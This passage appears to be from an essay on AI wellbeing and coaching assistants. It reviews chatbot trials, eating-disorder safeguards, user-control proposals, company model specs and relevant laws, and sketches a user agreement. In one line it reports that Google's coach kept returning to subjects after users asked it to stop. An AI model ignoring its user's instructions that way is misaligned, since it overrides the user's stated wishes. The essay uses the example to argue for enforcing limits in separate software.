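A chatbot that generates its replies can also help people at risk. Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College built Therabot, trained it on therapy dialogues curated by experts, and tested it on 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 access and put 104 on a waiting list. Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, had also worked on the original Tessa.

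National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports good results in all three groups. Among people at risk of an eating disorder, concerns about weight fell more with Therabot than without it, by d = 0.82 after four weeks and 0.63 after eight. These estimates are imprecise, and the interval for the eight-week estimate runs from 0.07 to 1.18. After eight weeks, scores on a standard 27-point depression questionnaire had fallen by 7.9 points with Therabot and 4.2 on the waiting list.

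Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a 51% reduction in depression symptoms among Therabot users. People on the waiting list improved more than half as much, so Therabot's own effect was smaller, though still substantial. Some of that effect may come from regular attention of any kind, so Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health calls for a comparison with another active treatment.

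The main difference between Therabot and the Tessa of 2023 was supervision. Trained staff checked all of Therabot's replies after it sent them, and contacted the user if one was inappropriate. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct Therabot, for example when it gave medical advice. That is about one intervention for every four users. At that rate, a product with a million users would need more than 260,000 interventions over a similar period, and few consumer apps have the staff for that. Michael Heinz, who led the trial, warns that no generative chatbot is ready to work in mental health without supervision.

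Therabot was also built as a treatment, whereas a coaching assistant may encourage weight loss that a vulnerable user should avoid. People in the trial's eating-disorder group were at high risk but did not have an established disorder. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* cites a pilot of another chatbot with 26 adults who were already ill. Their symptoms fell over time, but the pilot had no comparison group, so we can't attribute the improvement to the chatbot.

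### Safeguards and what they cost

Apps can start protecting people at sign-up, with a short questionnaire about eating, exercise, sleep and mood. The original Tessa study used an eating-disorder screen that, according to Chan and colleagues, detects 90% of people with anorexia but only 55% of those with purging disorder. It wrongly flags between 1% and 22% of people without a disorder, depending on the disorder being screened for. Suppose 80 of an app's 1,000 new users have an eating disorder, and a screen catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It will flag 56 people correctly and 92 wrongly, and miss 24.

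Most of the people it flags will therefore be fine. That is tolerable if the app responds by turning calorie counts off and explaining how to turn them on, but not if it locks all 148 people out. A harsh response would also teach people to lie on the questionnaire. Screening also requires the company to hold sensitive health data, and it can miss a disorder that begins a year later. For adolescents, age alone is reason enough to leave out weight-loss and calorie goals unless a clinician asks for them. This requires some form of age check, which some teenagers will get around.

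As a next step, the assistant can hide numbers, for example by recording a meal without showing its calories or reporting on sleep once a week without a score. This could spare an anxious user from feeling judged every day. But some people find the hidden information reassuring, as in the trial by Spina and colleagues, and someone counting carbohydrates for diabetes may need it. The assistant should tell the user what it is hiding and whether it still uses those figures to choose its suggestions.

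Floors on targets protect people whom screening misses. A minimum calorie goal would have prevented the target of minus 700 calories that one MyFitnessPal user reported, and a minimum number of rest days would stop an exercise plan from filling the whole week. A floor that suits most adults will be wrong for some, including people on a medically supervised very low-calorie diet and athletes in heavy training, so a clinician or coach needs a way to change it. Floors limit only the targets an assistant sets, so a user can still eat less, and Moody and colleagues note that people often get around warnings about low intake or find them motivating. An assistant should therefore refuse to set a target below the floor, but it should not show a red alert that someone could treat as an achievement.

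Later, the assistant can look for signs of compulsion. The survey of British pupils suggests that feeling obliged to track matters more than tracking a lot. Becca Caddy, in TechRadar's *If I feel guilty taking a device off, that's a warning sign*, recalls wearing several trackers at once, copying their data into spreadsheets every night and walking up to 30,000 steps a day. An assistant would learn more by asking "How would you feel about leaving the watch off tomorrow?" than by counting how often a person opens the app, which is the most obvious sign. The question would still be intrusive for someone who simply likes data. It would also work against the company's commercial interests, because compulsive users count as excellent customers by the usual measures of engagement.

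If the answer is worrying, the assistant can offer to pause a goal. It would stop scoring the goal and sending reminders, but keep the records and any streak. A pause may relieve someone who is injured or exhausted, but a planned walk may be one of the few things that gets a person with depression out of the house. The assistant should therefore pause only the goal that is causing trouble and agree with the user on a date to revisit it.

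Some people need help from another person. Chan and colleagues report that fewer than 20% of people who develop an eating disorder receive treatment. Giving them a link to a clinic doesn't seem to be enough. In *Effects of Chatbot Components to Facilitate Mental Health Services Use*, Fitzsimmons-Craft, Rackoff and colleagues tested four ways for a chatbot to encourage people to use mental health services, with 205 untreated people who had screened positive for an eating disorder. Repeated check-ins made a detectable difference to whether they used services, but information, motivational conversation and personalised recommendations did not.

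So this may be one of the few cases where a persistent assistant is worth the annoyance, provided the user can tell it to stop. The assistant also needs somewhere to refer people. But Dartmouth reports that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider, and referring people who don't need treatment would lengthen the wait. Therabot offered a button to call emergency services or a crisis line in case of immediate danger, and any coach that holds conversations should have one.

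### An adult who wants the tracker anyway

Suppose Leah, 34, had anorexia in her early twenties. She has been well for eight years, is training for a half-marathon and wants an assistant that counts her calories so that she eats enough. She answers the sign-up questions honestly, and the app turns her away.

The refusal is paternalistic. It also punishes her for telling the truth and does little to protect her, because she can download another app or use a notebook. The best argument for it is that the illness can shape the request. Someone who is relapsing may sincerely say she is only training, and an app can't examine her the way a doctor could. A company may also decline to help with something it thinks dangerous, and refusing to plan a 900-calorie diet for Leah interferes with her much less than banning her from tracking her runs.

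A better response would be to accept Leah, explain the risk once and offer a setup that suits her reason for tracking. The assistant could tell her when she has eaten too little for a long run and never praise her for eating less. While she is well, she could also choose a friend or clinician the assistant would suggest she call if her meals shrink, and set a two-day delay on any change to her minimum intake. The delay would give her time to reconsider a change made on a bad evening, and it would not be paternalistic because she chose it herself. She might still relapse, and refusing her would at least have kept the assistant from contributing to it.

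## Giving the user control, and the rules that apply

Leah could set her own two-day delay, but Judith has had little say in anything beyond her five goals. Several groups of researchers have proposed ways to give users more control, and developers and legislators have started writing rules.

### Choosing a role

Anderson and colleagues blame some of the trouble on chatbots having only one role. A typical chatbot does what the user asks unless a safety rule forbids it, which leaves little room between agreeing and refusing. Users complain that it flatters them, then complain when the company makes it colder. Anderson and colleagues propose an opt-in wellbeing mode that would let people choose among three roles. A concierge carries out requests, a collaborator thinks a problem through with the user, and a coach challenges the user when it matters.

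Suppose Judith asks her assistant to move her bedtime reminder from eleven to half past twelve. A concierge moves it. A collaborator asks what has changed and helps her pick a time. A coach points out that she wanted seven hours of sleep and gets up at seven, so the new time leaves six and a half at most. If she still wants the change, the coach moves the reminder, because the user can always override the model, change the goal or switch roles. The coach must briefly justify any pushback by her goals or by evidence, so "You'll only regret it" would not be enough.

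Besides offering a menu of three roles, the company would have to explain in plain language when each role will challenge the user, how it treats risky requests and what the company optimises it for. The company would also have to repeat its tests after every major update, since an update could make the coach more flattering without changing the menu. The software would check for patterns across conversations, such as repeated requests for reassurance, disrupted sleep or reliance on the assistant for ordinary decisions. If it found one, it would slow down, describe the pattern and ask whether the user wanted a different role.

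Nobody has tested these three roles together. People may pick the concierge because it is the least annoying, and then get none of the benefit. Anderson and colleagues would accept that as the user's choice.

### Who interprets the user's life

An assistant can also take over deciding what a person's experiences mean. In *Reflective Agency*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) want people to decide this for themselves. Their Reflective Agency Framework has five principles, drawn from Aristotle and the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Don Ihde. Applied to Judith's assistant, the principles would require roughly the following.

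- Internal origination: the user starts the reflection and supplies its meaning. On Sunday the assistant would ask Judith how her week went before giving its own account.
- Calibrated responsiveness: the software helps more when she is struggling and less when she isn't, by making offers that she can accept, postpone or reject.
- Reflective ambiguity: the software leaves room for several interpretations. Judith may sleep badly because she watches videos, or watch videos because she can't sleep.
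- Transparency of mediation: she can see how the software reached a conclusion. A remark about takeaways would list the purchases behind it, and she would spot her neighbour's dinner at once.
- Self-continuity and ethical flourishing: the software connects this month with earlier ones and with what she values, instead of rewarding her for logging every day.

Kim and colleagues used the framework to compare six journaling apps: Day One, Mindsera, Replika, Rosebud, Wysa and Youper. Day One left almost everything to the writer, while Mindsera automatically turned entries into summaries such as "25% stress and 75% frustration". When a user mentioned ongoing stress, Wysa suggested a gratitude list by default, which could overlook the cause of the stress. None of the six clearly identified itself as AI during ordinary use, although Wysa did so if asked.

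The researchers also surveyed 20 people who had used at least one of the apps. Sixteen wanted to reflect always or mostly on their own initiative, and 13 doubted that an entry rephrased by AI would still reflect their own thoughts. Yet 13 also chose reminders and notifications to help them build the habit, and only four chose feedback on request. So they seem to have minded a prompt to reflect much less than being told what their reflections meant. By that standard, an assistant could send a reminder like "It's time for your Sunday review" but shouldn't tell users "You were stressed this week."

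With 20 people, these numbers are only suggestive. The app comparison measures the apps against the framework's own standards, so it can't show that people do better with an app that follows the five principles. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that what users prefer may not match how they fare in the long run.

### Consent after the first day

In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), most of whom work at Google DeepMind or Google Research, look at the whole relationship between a person and an assistant. They take four values from human relationships (benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care) and treat them as a minimum, leaving people free to decide what else they want from an assistant.

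A user's relationship with an assistant fails on benefit if its burdens consistently outweigh what it gives her. It fails on flourishing if the assistant agrees with everything she says, leaving her no reason to question herself. To protect autonomy, Manzini and colleagues would rule out designs meant to make users emotionally dependent, such as an assistant that claims to have missed the user. Care is the company's duty, because software can only simulate concern.

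They doubt that accepting terms and conditions on the first day can cover years of use, because people often don't read the terms and nobody can foresee every way a general assistant will affect them. But asking for consent too often would wear people out, and they leave the right balance to further research.

The duty of care matters most when a service ends. Manzini and colleagues imagine a visually impaired person who turns down a support programme because an assistant already helps them get around the city. If the company then withdraws the assistant, that person has neither. In early 2023, the company Luka removed some features of its Replika companions, and users felt they had lost a close friend. Judith depends on her assistant much less, but she would still want notice and a copy of her records.

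The paper also explains why users need formal controls. A human coach who betrays a client has to face her anger and loses her trust. An assistant has no feelings to appeal to, so Judith's disappointment changes nothing unless the company or the law gives it some effect.

This is a philosophical argument, and it relies on an analogy that Manzini and colleagues themselves question. Some people may want an assistant because it isn't like a person.

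### Where the proposals conflict

Internal origination requires reflection to start with Judith, but a coach that waits for her to raise the subject can't help her at 11:25. A standing request removes much of this conflict. If she asks in December for a reminder at eleven, the initiative is hers even on nights when she has forgotten the request. The conflict returns when the assistant notices something she hasn't thought of, such as that her worst nights follow late shifts. Anderson and colleagues' coach would tell her and give its reasons, whereas Kim and colleagues would have it first ask what she thinks is going on.

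Ambiguity can also make an explanation less clear, but the assistant can separate facts from causes. It should say plainly that the watch recorded five hours and fifty minutes of sleep, and leave open why she slept so little.

The trade-off between memory and privacy is harder. An assistant needs a long record of someone's private life to watch for harmful patterns or connect their experiences this winter with those of last winter. In Kim and colleagues' survey, 16 of the 20 people chose privacy as a reason to trust a journaling tool, more than chose any other reason. Anderson and colleagues concede that tracking long-term outcomes could encourage surveillance, and they ask for voluntary, minimal measures.

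Designers can reduce the conflict by keeping only the data needed to answer a particular question. To compare two winters, the assistant needs about 52 weekly averages a year, while a watch that measures heart rate every five seconds produces about 6.3 million readings a year. But a weekly average can hide three terrible nights, and deleting old conversations may delete the first signs of an eating disorder. People at higher risk may reasonably choose to let the assistant keep their data for longer than Judith needs.

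Renewing consent also takes the user's time. If the assistant asked Judith about each of her five goals every month, she would get 60 questions a year. Reviewing all five together every three months would mean four reviews a year.

### A coach that people could ignore

A right to override an AI's suggestions matters only if people use it. *I followed what felt right, not what I was told* (Taheri, El Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on ableism, or prejudice against disabled people, in which many did. Participants chatted by text with a simulated disabled character at a party or in an office, and 80 of them also saw private suggestions from an AI coach about what to write next.

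The researchers had built the coach to give half of those 80 participants subtly prejudiced advice, such as to ask Alex whether his disability made it harder to enjoy the party. It gave the other half inclusive advice, such as to ask whether he was enjoying himself. Afterwards, 34 of the 80 (42.5%) described rejecting or ignoring suggestions, mostly in the group with the prejudiced coach. Another 32 described following at least some of the advice. Even the inclusive coach irritated some people. One participant remarked, "That ship had sailed," about being told to return to a subject after the conversation had moved on to films.

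The 34 people are evidence that users will overrule advice they can see is bad. They can't be used to estimate a rejection rate for coaching assistants, because the researchers designed half the coaches to be objectionable. The counts also come from the researchers' reading of written comments, and they aren't consistent across the paper. Elsewhere, explicit rejection in the prejudiced-coach group is reported as one-third, or about 13 of 40 people, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 34 drawn mostly from that group.

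The setting was also much easier than Judith's. It involved one short conversation, the advice concerned how to treat somebody else, and participants lost nothing by ignoring it. Judith's assistant has data on her habits and can repeat its advice the next day. People may also be worse at resisting advice they like, so an override button protects them less from a charming coach than from a rude one. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, more than half of the participants chose to keep talking to the flattering chatbot.

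One result supports letting people argue with a coach. Participants with the prejudiced coach improved the most at telling ableist scenes from neutral ones, and the researchers suggest that rejecting bad advice made them think. But their ratings also became more negative overall, and nobody should deliberately give users bad advice without their consent, even to sharpen their judgement.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

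Many coaching apps run on a language model from another company, so that company's rules also matter. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from OpenAI, announced a revision on 29 October 2026, organised around five values that include human agency and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care means paying attention to the circumstances of those affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. The revision also explains how models should use conversations and memories to work out what someone wants.

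An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) dealt directly with unsolicited advice. If a conversation seemed to be heading against the user's long-term goals, the model was to mention this briefly and respectfully, then accept the user's decision. This is close to the coach Anderson and colleagues want. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the revision similar to the old version in philosophy and practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Judith's video at 11:25 is a hard case, because supporting her agency could mean reminding her of her plan or leaving her alone.

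In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a long statement of the values it wants its chatbot Claude to have. The company asks Claude to care about people's long-term wellbeing while respecting their right to make their own decisions. Claude should not flatter users or try to increase their engagement or reliance. Relying on Claude is fine if the person would endorse it on reflection, so Claude should treat someone who just wants working code differently from someone who wants to learn programming. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while helping them find support elsewhere. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally favour the user's autonomy. Anthropic also considers it a failure if Claude moralises when nobody asked.

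So both companies allow some unasked advice and expect the model to give way afterwards, but they differ on what should motivate it. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that it doesn't want its models to independently pursue the company's goal of benefiting humanity, because OpenAI would then be settling moral questions on a very broad scale. Anthropic wants Claude itself to care how the user's life goes. If Judith has said she wants more sleep, both approaches would permit a short remark about a midnight video. If she has never mentioned sleep but sounds exhausted, Anthropic's approach probably gives the model more reason to speak up. Speaking up could be kind or the start of ends paternalism.

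Neither document gives Judith much control over a coaching app. They mainly guide what a model writes, while the app's software may decide when to send a notification, as it does in Bloom. The app's maker also has more authority over the model than Judith does. OpenAI lets developers direct the model in their applications within OpenAI's limits, and lets users direct it within the limits the developer sets. Anthropic lets businesses restrict what Claude does for users, but not turn it against users' basic interests. A company could therefore probably instruct either model to mention step counts every day. Both documents also describe how the models are meant to behave, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave that way.

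### Which laws reach a coaching app

The European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The main ban applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A second ban covers exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It doesn't require a deceptive technique, but the exploitation must distort behaviour and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm.

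An app that nags Judith about her steps comes nowhere near this. Even hidden steering may be legal if it is good for people. In its 2025 guidelines on the bans, the European Commission gave the example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, which it considered unlikely to cause significant harm. The ban therefore targets harm and does not cover most paternalism. It might apply to a coach that covertly pushed someone with anorexia to eat less. A more ordinary duty, in force since August 2026, is to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. Some of the journaling apps that Kim and colleagues examined might have to change to meet it.

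In the United States, whether a wellness app is regulated as a medical device depends largely on what the company claims it is for. Federal law excludes software from the definition of a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. The Food and Drug Administration also generally doesn't regulate low-risk products that link healthy habits to a lower risk of certain chronic conditions, if the link is well accepted. An app can therefore tell Judith that walking is part of a healthy life and may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure. If it claimed to treat her high blood pressure, or adjusted her medication, it would probably count as a device. A wellness app doesn't have to show the agency that it works, though the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims.

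State laws on companion chatbots could also cover some self-improvement assistants. New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship. Its definition includes remembering past interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. A coach that remembers Judith's week and asks each evening how she is feeling comes close to that description. Operators must have a way to detect talk of suicide and refer people to crisis services, and must regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. It adds protections for minors and lets injured users sue.

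Whether therapy laws apply depends more on what the product does and claims. Since August 2025, Illinois has barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The law exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. Nevada has a similar ban, while Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and limits what they do with users' data.

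None of these chatbot and therapy laws covers a step counter. They probably don't cover Judith's assistant either while it sticks to walks, budgets and bedtimes, but a companion law could apply if it started keeping her company on lonely evenings. She lives in Ohio, so these other states' laws don't protect her directly, although companies sometimes apply one state's rules to everyone.

Privacy law affects everyday control more directly. European users can ask a company to erase their data, and must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. The main American health privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors, hospitals and insurers, but generally not apps that people choose for themselves. American companies can therefore often decide how easy it is to leave. Washington State has filled part of this gap by giving people a right to have their consumer health data deleted.

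### A specification for Judith

Suppose Judith sets up her assistant again on 1 December 2026, this time with an agreement that she can read on one screen.

| Item | What Judith and the assistant agree |
|---|---|
| Role | Coach for bedtime, collaborator for meals and money, concierge for everything else. It may object to a request once, with a reason based on her goals, and then does as she asks. |
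| Goals | Sleep seven hours; put the phone away by eleven; walk 6,000 to 9,000 steps, with Tuesdays and Sundays off; cook at home most nights; save $3,000 for the roof, spending at most $80 a week on restaurants. Only Judith can add a goal or change a target. |
| Data | Sleep and step totals, restaurant purchases, her savings balance, meals she chooses to log, whether she is on a call, and whether her phone is in use at eleven (but not what she is watching). No location, private messages or medical records. Daily details last 30 days, and weekly totals last until the agreement ends. |
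| Permitted messages | A bedtime reminder if the phone is in use at eleven; one walk suggestion between three and five on weekdays except Tuesday; a review on Sunday. At most two messages a day, each with its reason, and none during a call. |
| Forbidden subjects | Her weight, her character and how she compares with other people. |
| Expiry | 28 February 2027. The assistant asks once whether she wants to renew, and takes no answer as a no. |
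| Pause | One tap, or the word "pause", stops messages about one goal or all of them until she restarts them. The assistant doesn't ask why. |
| Deletion | One tap stops the assistant and all use of her data, including its notes and anything it has learned about her. The company erases everything after seven days, and she can change her mind until then. |
| Closure | If the company ends the service, it gives her 90 days' notice and a copy of her records. |

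Ordinary software should enforce the limits on messages and data, the expiry date and the pause. A language model might stop following an instruction or generate a reason to override it, and Google's coach kept returning to subjects after users had asked it to stop. Separate software would block a third message on the same day, however highly the model rated it. A filter for forbidden subjects will make some mistakes, so Judith also needs a way to report any message the filter should have blocked.

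Immediate erasure would be simpler and more private, but waiting seven days gives Judith time to change her mind if she taps the button in a temper at 11:25 and risks losing the record of her savings. The company also shouldn't train its models on her data without separate permission, since it can't easily remove what a model has already learned.

Few people would write such an agreement from scratch. The assistant could propose one after a five-minute conversation and let Judith edit it. Its suggestions would still influence her, as Anderson and colleagues warn about defaults in general, so the starting version should let the assistant collect and send little.

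With this agreement in place on the Wednesday in November, the assistant would have said nothing at seven about her short nights, and her watch would not have vibrated at 10:50 while she was dealing with the driver outside Toledo. She would still have got the suggestion to walk at four. The bedtime reminder would have come at eleven, after she had been watching for about 25 minutes, instead of at 11:25. On Sunday the assistant would have asked whether anyone was paying her back for the Thai food.

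She would also have lost the warning at seven about a third short night, which could be useful before a long drive, and she would have to add it herself. If she grew tired of the bedtime reminder in January, she could pause it and keep the walks. If she ignored the renewal question on 28 February, the assistant would send her nothing on 1 March.

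## Testing whether users end up better off

When Judith's agreement expires on 28 February, the company will know how many messages she opened, how she rated them and how often she met her goals, but not whether her winter went better than it would have without the assistant.

People can open an assistant often and rate it highly without being helped by it. Whether they meet their goals can also be misleading, though it seems like firmer evidence. Suppose Judith slept seven hours on most nights in February and put $1,100 towards the roof. She may have slept more because freight is quiet in winter. She may have saved the money by dropping Friday dinners with a friend, which weren't among her listed goals. She may also have come to dread the Sunday review. In the diabetes prevention trial, app users succeeded as often as people with human coaches but rated their programme lower in every area.

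A fair test therefore has to measure more of Judith's life than her goals, and it needs an estimate of how her life would have gone without the assistant. To get that estimate, researchers randomly give some people the assistant and others something else. The result can change completely depending on what the second group gets.

### Advice that people followed

For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the British population. Each person picked health, careers or relationships, answered questions about their situation and then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned about 256 people to each of nine conditions. Eight of these combined three choices about the chatbot's instructions: whether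 to stress safety, whether to ask for concrete steps, and whether to include the person's details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth, the control, people talked to the chatbot about a hobby.

Two to three weeks later, 95% of them answered a second survey. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed a hobby. People were hardly more cautious when more was at stake, and 62% of those with the most severe problems still reported following the advice. In an exploratory analysis, people were also more likely to follow the advice when the chatbot had flattered them more.

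The researchers combined many questionnaires on mood, sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life into one wellbeing score, on which people typically differ by about one unit. Straight after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, after adjusting for starting scores. By the second survey the gap was 0.02, with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, so any lasting average difference was small. The early gap doesn't necessarily mean that the advice groups felt worse after the conversation than before it. Luettgau and colleagues write in one place that the advice made people feel worse, and in another that both kinds of conversation gave a temporary lift.

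People followed the chatbot's advice slightly more often when it had their personal details (77.7%, compared with 73.6% without them), and their wellbeing at the second survey was 0.05 higher. But they were still no better off than people who had chatted about hobbies. The details seem to have offset a small harm from dwelling on a problem. An assistant with months of notes about a user could have a larger effect, good or bad.

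The personal-advice group and the hobby group both spent 20 minutes with friendly software, filled in the same questionnaires and knew they were in a study, so comparing them isolates the effect of discussing a personal problem and getting advice about it. People who followed the personal advice gained 0.11 in wellbeing relative to those who ignored it. Without the hobby group, that would have looked like a success, but the equivalent gap in the hobby group was larger, at 0.17. Acting on any advice may be good for people. More likely, people who are ready to make changes, or who like to report good news, show larger gains whatever the advice is about.

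The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether either conversation was better than none. The 75.6% figure also doesn't measure how many people changed their behaviour, because someone who already meant to see a doctor would count as having followed the chatbot's advice to see one.

There are other reasons not to apply the findings directly to a coach. Each person had one conversation, whereas Judith's assistant can message her every day for months. The model dated from May 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced it. Nobody checked whether people had done what they reported. A second model screened every reply and had GPT-4o rewrite any that looked harmful. Without that filter, 22 people, or about 1%, would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. The trial is good evidence that one ordinary, filtered conversation does little lasting good or harm on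 average, but much weaker evidence about repeated coaching or people in crisis.

### Weeks and months of use

Other trials gave people an app to use repeatedly. Flourish is a wellbeing app whose chatbot, Sunnie, asks how users feel and suggests activities such as journaling or complimenting someone. The app also awards badges and streaks. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to six weeks with the app or to a waiting list. They asked students with the app to use it at least twice a week, and on average the students used it on three or four days.

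At the end, students with the app reported more positive moods than those without (d = 0.33). Over the six weeks they also did slightly better on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and "flourishing", a broad measure that includes having meaning and good relationships. The researchers detected no difference in negative moods, depression, anxiety or stress.

Even a control group that gets no intervention is useful. Loneliness fell in both groups as the term went on, so comparing app users before and after would have credited the app with a drop that came from students making friends. Mindfulness held steady among students with the app but fell among those on the waiting list, so the same comparison would have shown no change and missed the benefit.

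The benefits are plausible but uncertain. Six of 12 outcomes met the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, far more than chance would normally produce. But all six met it fairly narrowly, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, and results from overlapping questionnaires tend to meet or miss the threshold together. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and a third owns shares in it, though the three who ran recruitment and data collection had no such ties.

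*The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports a larger trial in Mexico that found stronger and longer-lasting benefits. The researchers recruited 1,964 women with at least mild psychological distress through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. They randomly chose 983 to get free access to Mindsurf immediately, while the other 981 had to wait six months. Mindsurf combines a mood diary and guided exercises with a chatbot that uses techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

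Over the six months, women with access scored 0.29 standard deviations better on a combined measure of mental health, which means that a randomly chosen woman with access would do better than one without about 58% of the time. Half of the women with access had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 62% of those without. Women with access also slept about ten minutes longer a night and missed about two fewer days of work in total. Economists and mental health experts surveyed by the researchers had predicted less than half the benefit that appeared in the first two months. The trial should raise their estimates, but such a large surprise is also a reason to run a second trial.

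The women achieved this with little use of the app. In the first week, 82% of them opened it, but by the last week only 10% did, and they used it for an average of about four hours in total over six months. Yet the benefit to mental health shrank only slightly, from about 0.30 standard deviations after one month to 0.25 after six, so the fall in opens was a poor measure of whether Mindsurf was helping. Angelucci and colleagues suggest that the women learned useful habits early and no longer needed the app. Consistent with this, women with access reported more use of breathing exercises, regular sleep routines and other practices the app recommends.

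The third trial tested Rosie, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy, parenting and child development, and found no benefit. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that researchers gave either Rosie or a monthly children's book club to 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups in the United States. All were pregnant or had a baby younger than six months. After 12 months, the Rosie group scored 0.10 points higher on a 21-point anxiety scale and 0.23 points lower on a 27-point depression scale. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero, and the two groups slept almost exactly the same amount.

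Low use doesn't explain the result, since 98% of the chatbot group asked at least one question. The researchers encouraged use by paying them 50 cents per question, up to $45. People who used Rosie more slept half an hour longer than lighter users but scored 1.6 points higher on anxiety. Neither difference shows what Rosie caused, since anxious parents, for example, may ask more questions.

### What a waiting list measures

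The Flourish and Mindsurf trials compared an app with a waiting list and found benefits, while the British and Rosie trials gave the control group something else to do and found none. There are good reasons to expect an app to look better against a waiting list than against another activity, but four trials that differ in so many ways can't establish that pattern.

Suppose someone's depression score falls by six points over two months of using a coaching app. It would have fallen by three points without the app, because people tend to sign up during a bad spell and bad spells pass. It falls another two because somebody is taking an interest and the person expects to improve. The coaching itself accounts for the remaining point.

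| What researchers compare the app with | Improvement they credit to it |
|---|---|
| The same people before they started | 6 points |
| A waiting list | 3 points |
| An equally engaging app without the coaching | 1 point |

A waiting list removes only the first three points. It may also discourage people from looking for help elsewhere, since they expect to get it free in six months. In the Mexican trial, women with the app were 35% more likely to have seen a therapist in the previous month. Angelucci and colleagues think the app eased their symptoms enough to make therapy more manageable or more useful. That is plausible, but some women in the control group may also have put off therapy because they were waiting for the app.

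People on a waiting list know they are on it, and people given an app may give more favorable answers on questionnaires out of gratitude. Angelucci and colleagues checked for this by telling some randomly chosen participants what result the researchers hoped for, which did not increase the measured benefit. The benefit was also no larger among women who tended to give socially approved answers, so politeness is unlikely to explain the results. A placebo effect is harder to rule out, because a woman who believes she is getting help may really sleep better, whatever the chatbot tells her.

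The two points from attention and hope are as real as the others to the person who feels better. A health service choosing between a cheap app and nothing at all can reasonably use the waiting-list figure. But anyone deciding whether coaching justifies its interruptions and criticism needs the figure in the last row of the table.

An active control, which gives the comparison group something worthwhile to do, can also make an app look less effective than it would if that group got nothing. In a pilot study, *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers*, the comparison group was a book club that received children's books every month. Anxiety and stress fell among Rosie's users over three months, but their progress did not differ significantly from the book club's. The researchers point out that the club may have helped too, through enjoyment,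 support and time with the child.

Rosie may have done worse than Woebot and Therabot because of its control group, its participants' milder symptoms or its purpose. 2 Minute Medicine's *Mental health chatbot Woebot shown to help with postpartum depression and anxiety* reports large benefits from six weeks with Woebot, in a trial that compared new mothers using it with others on a waiting list. All 184 women had screened positive for depression or anxiety, and Woebot gave its users daily therapy exercises. The Therabot trial also used a waiting list and recruited people with serious symptoms. Rosie was built to answer questions about babies, and half of the people in its trial began with a depression score of 3 or less out of 27, which left little for any app to improve.

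### Finding the few who get worse

Average results can hide harm to a minority, so Luettgau and colleagues also counted individuals who deteriorated. On two short questionnaires, one for depression and one for anxiety, they counted people who crossed the threshold for a possible disorder and people whose score worsened by at least two points. Between 6% and 8% of people deteriorated in every condition, including the hobby group. Some people get worse in any three weeks, so the harm a coach does is the increase over that background rate. Without a control group, the same results would have seemed to show that the coach had harmed one in 14 users.

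Suppose 7% of people deteriorate without a coach and 9% with one. Among a million users, that would be 20,000 extra people. The number of people needed in each group to detect the difference is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0651 + 0.0819)}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}900$$

Here $p_1$ is 0.07 and $p_2$ is 0.09. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the harm if it exists. The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so detecting a small difference takes a very large trial.

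| Deteriorate without the coach | Deteriorate with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 12% | 540 |
| 7% | 9% | 2,900 |
| 7% | 8% | 10,900 |

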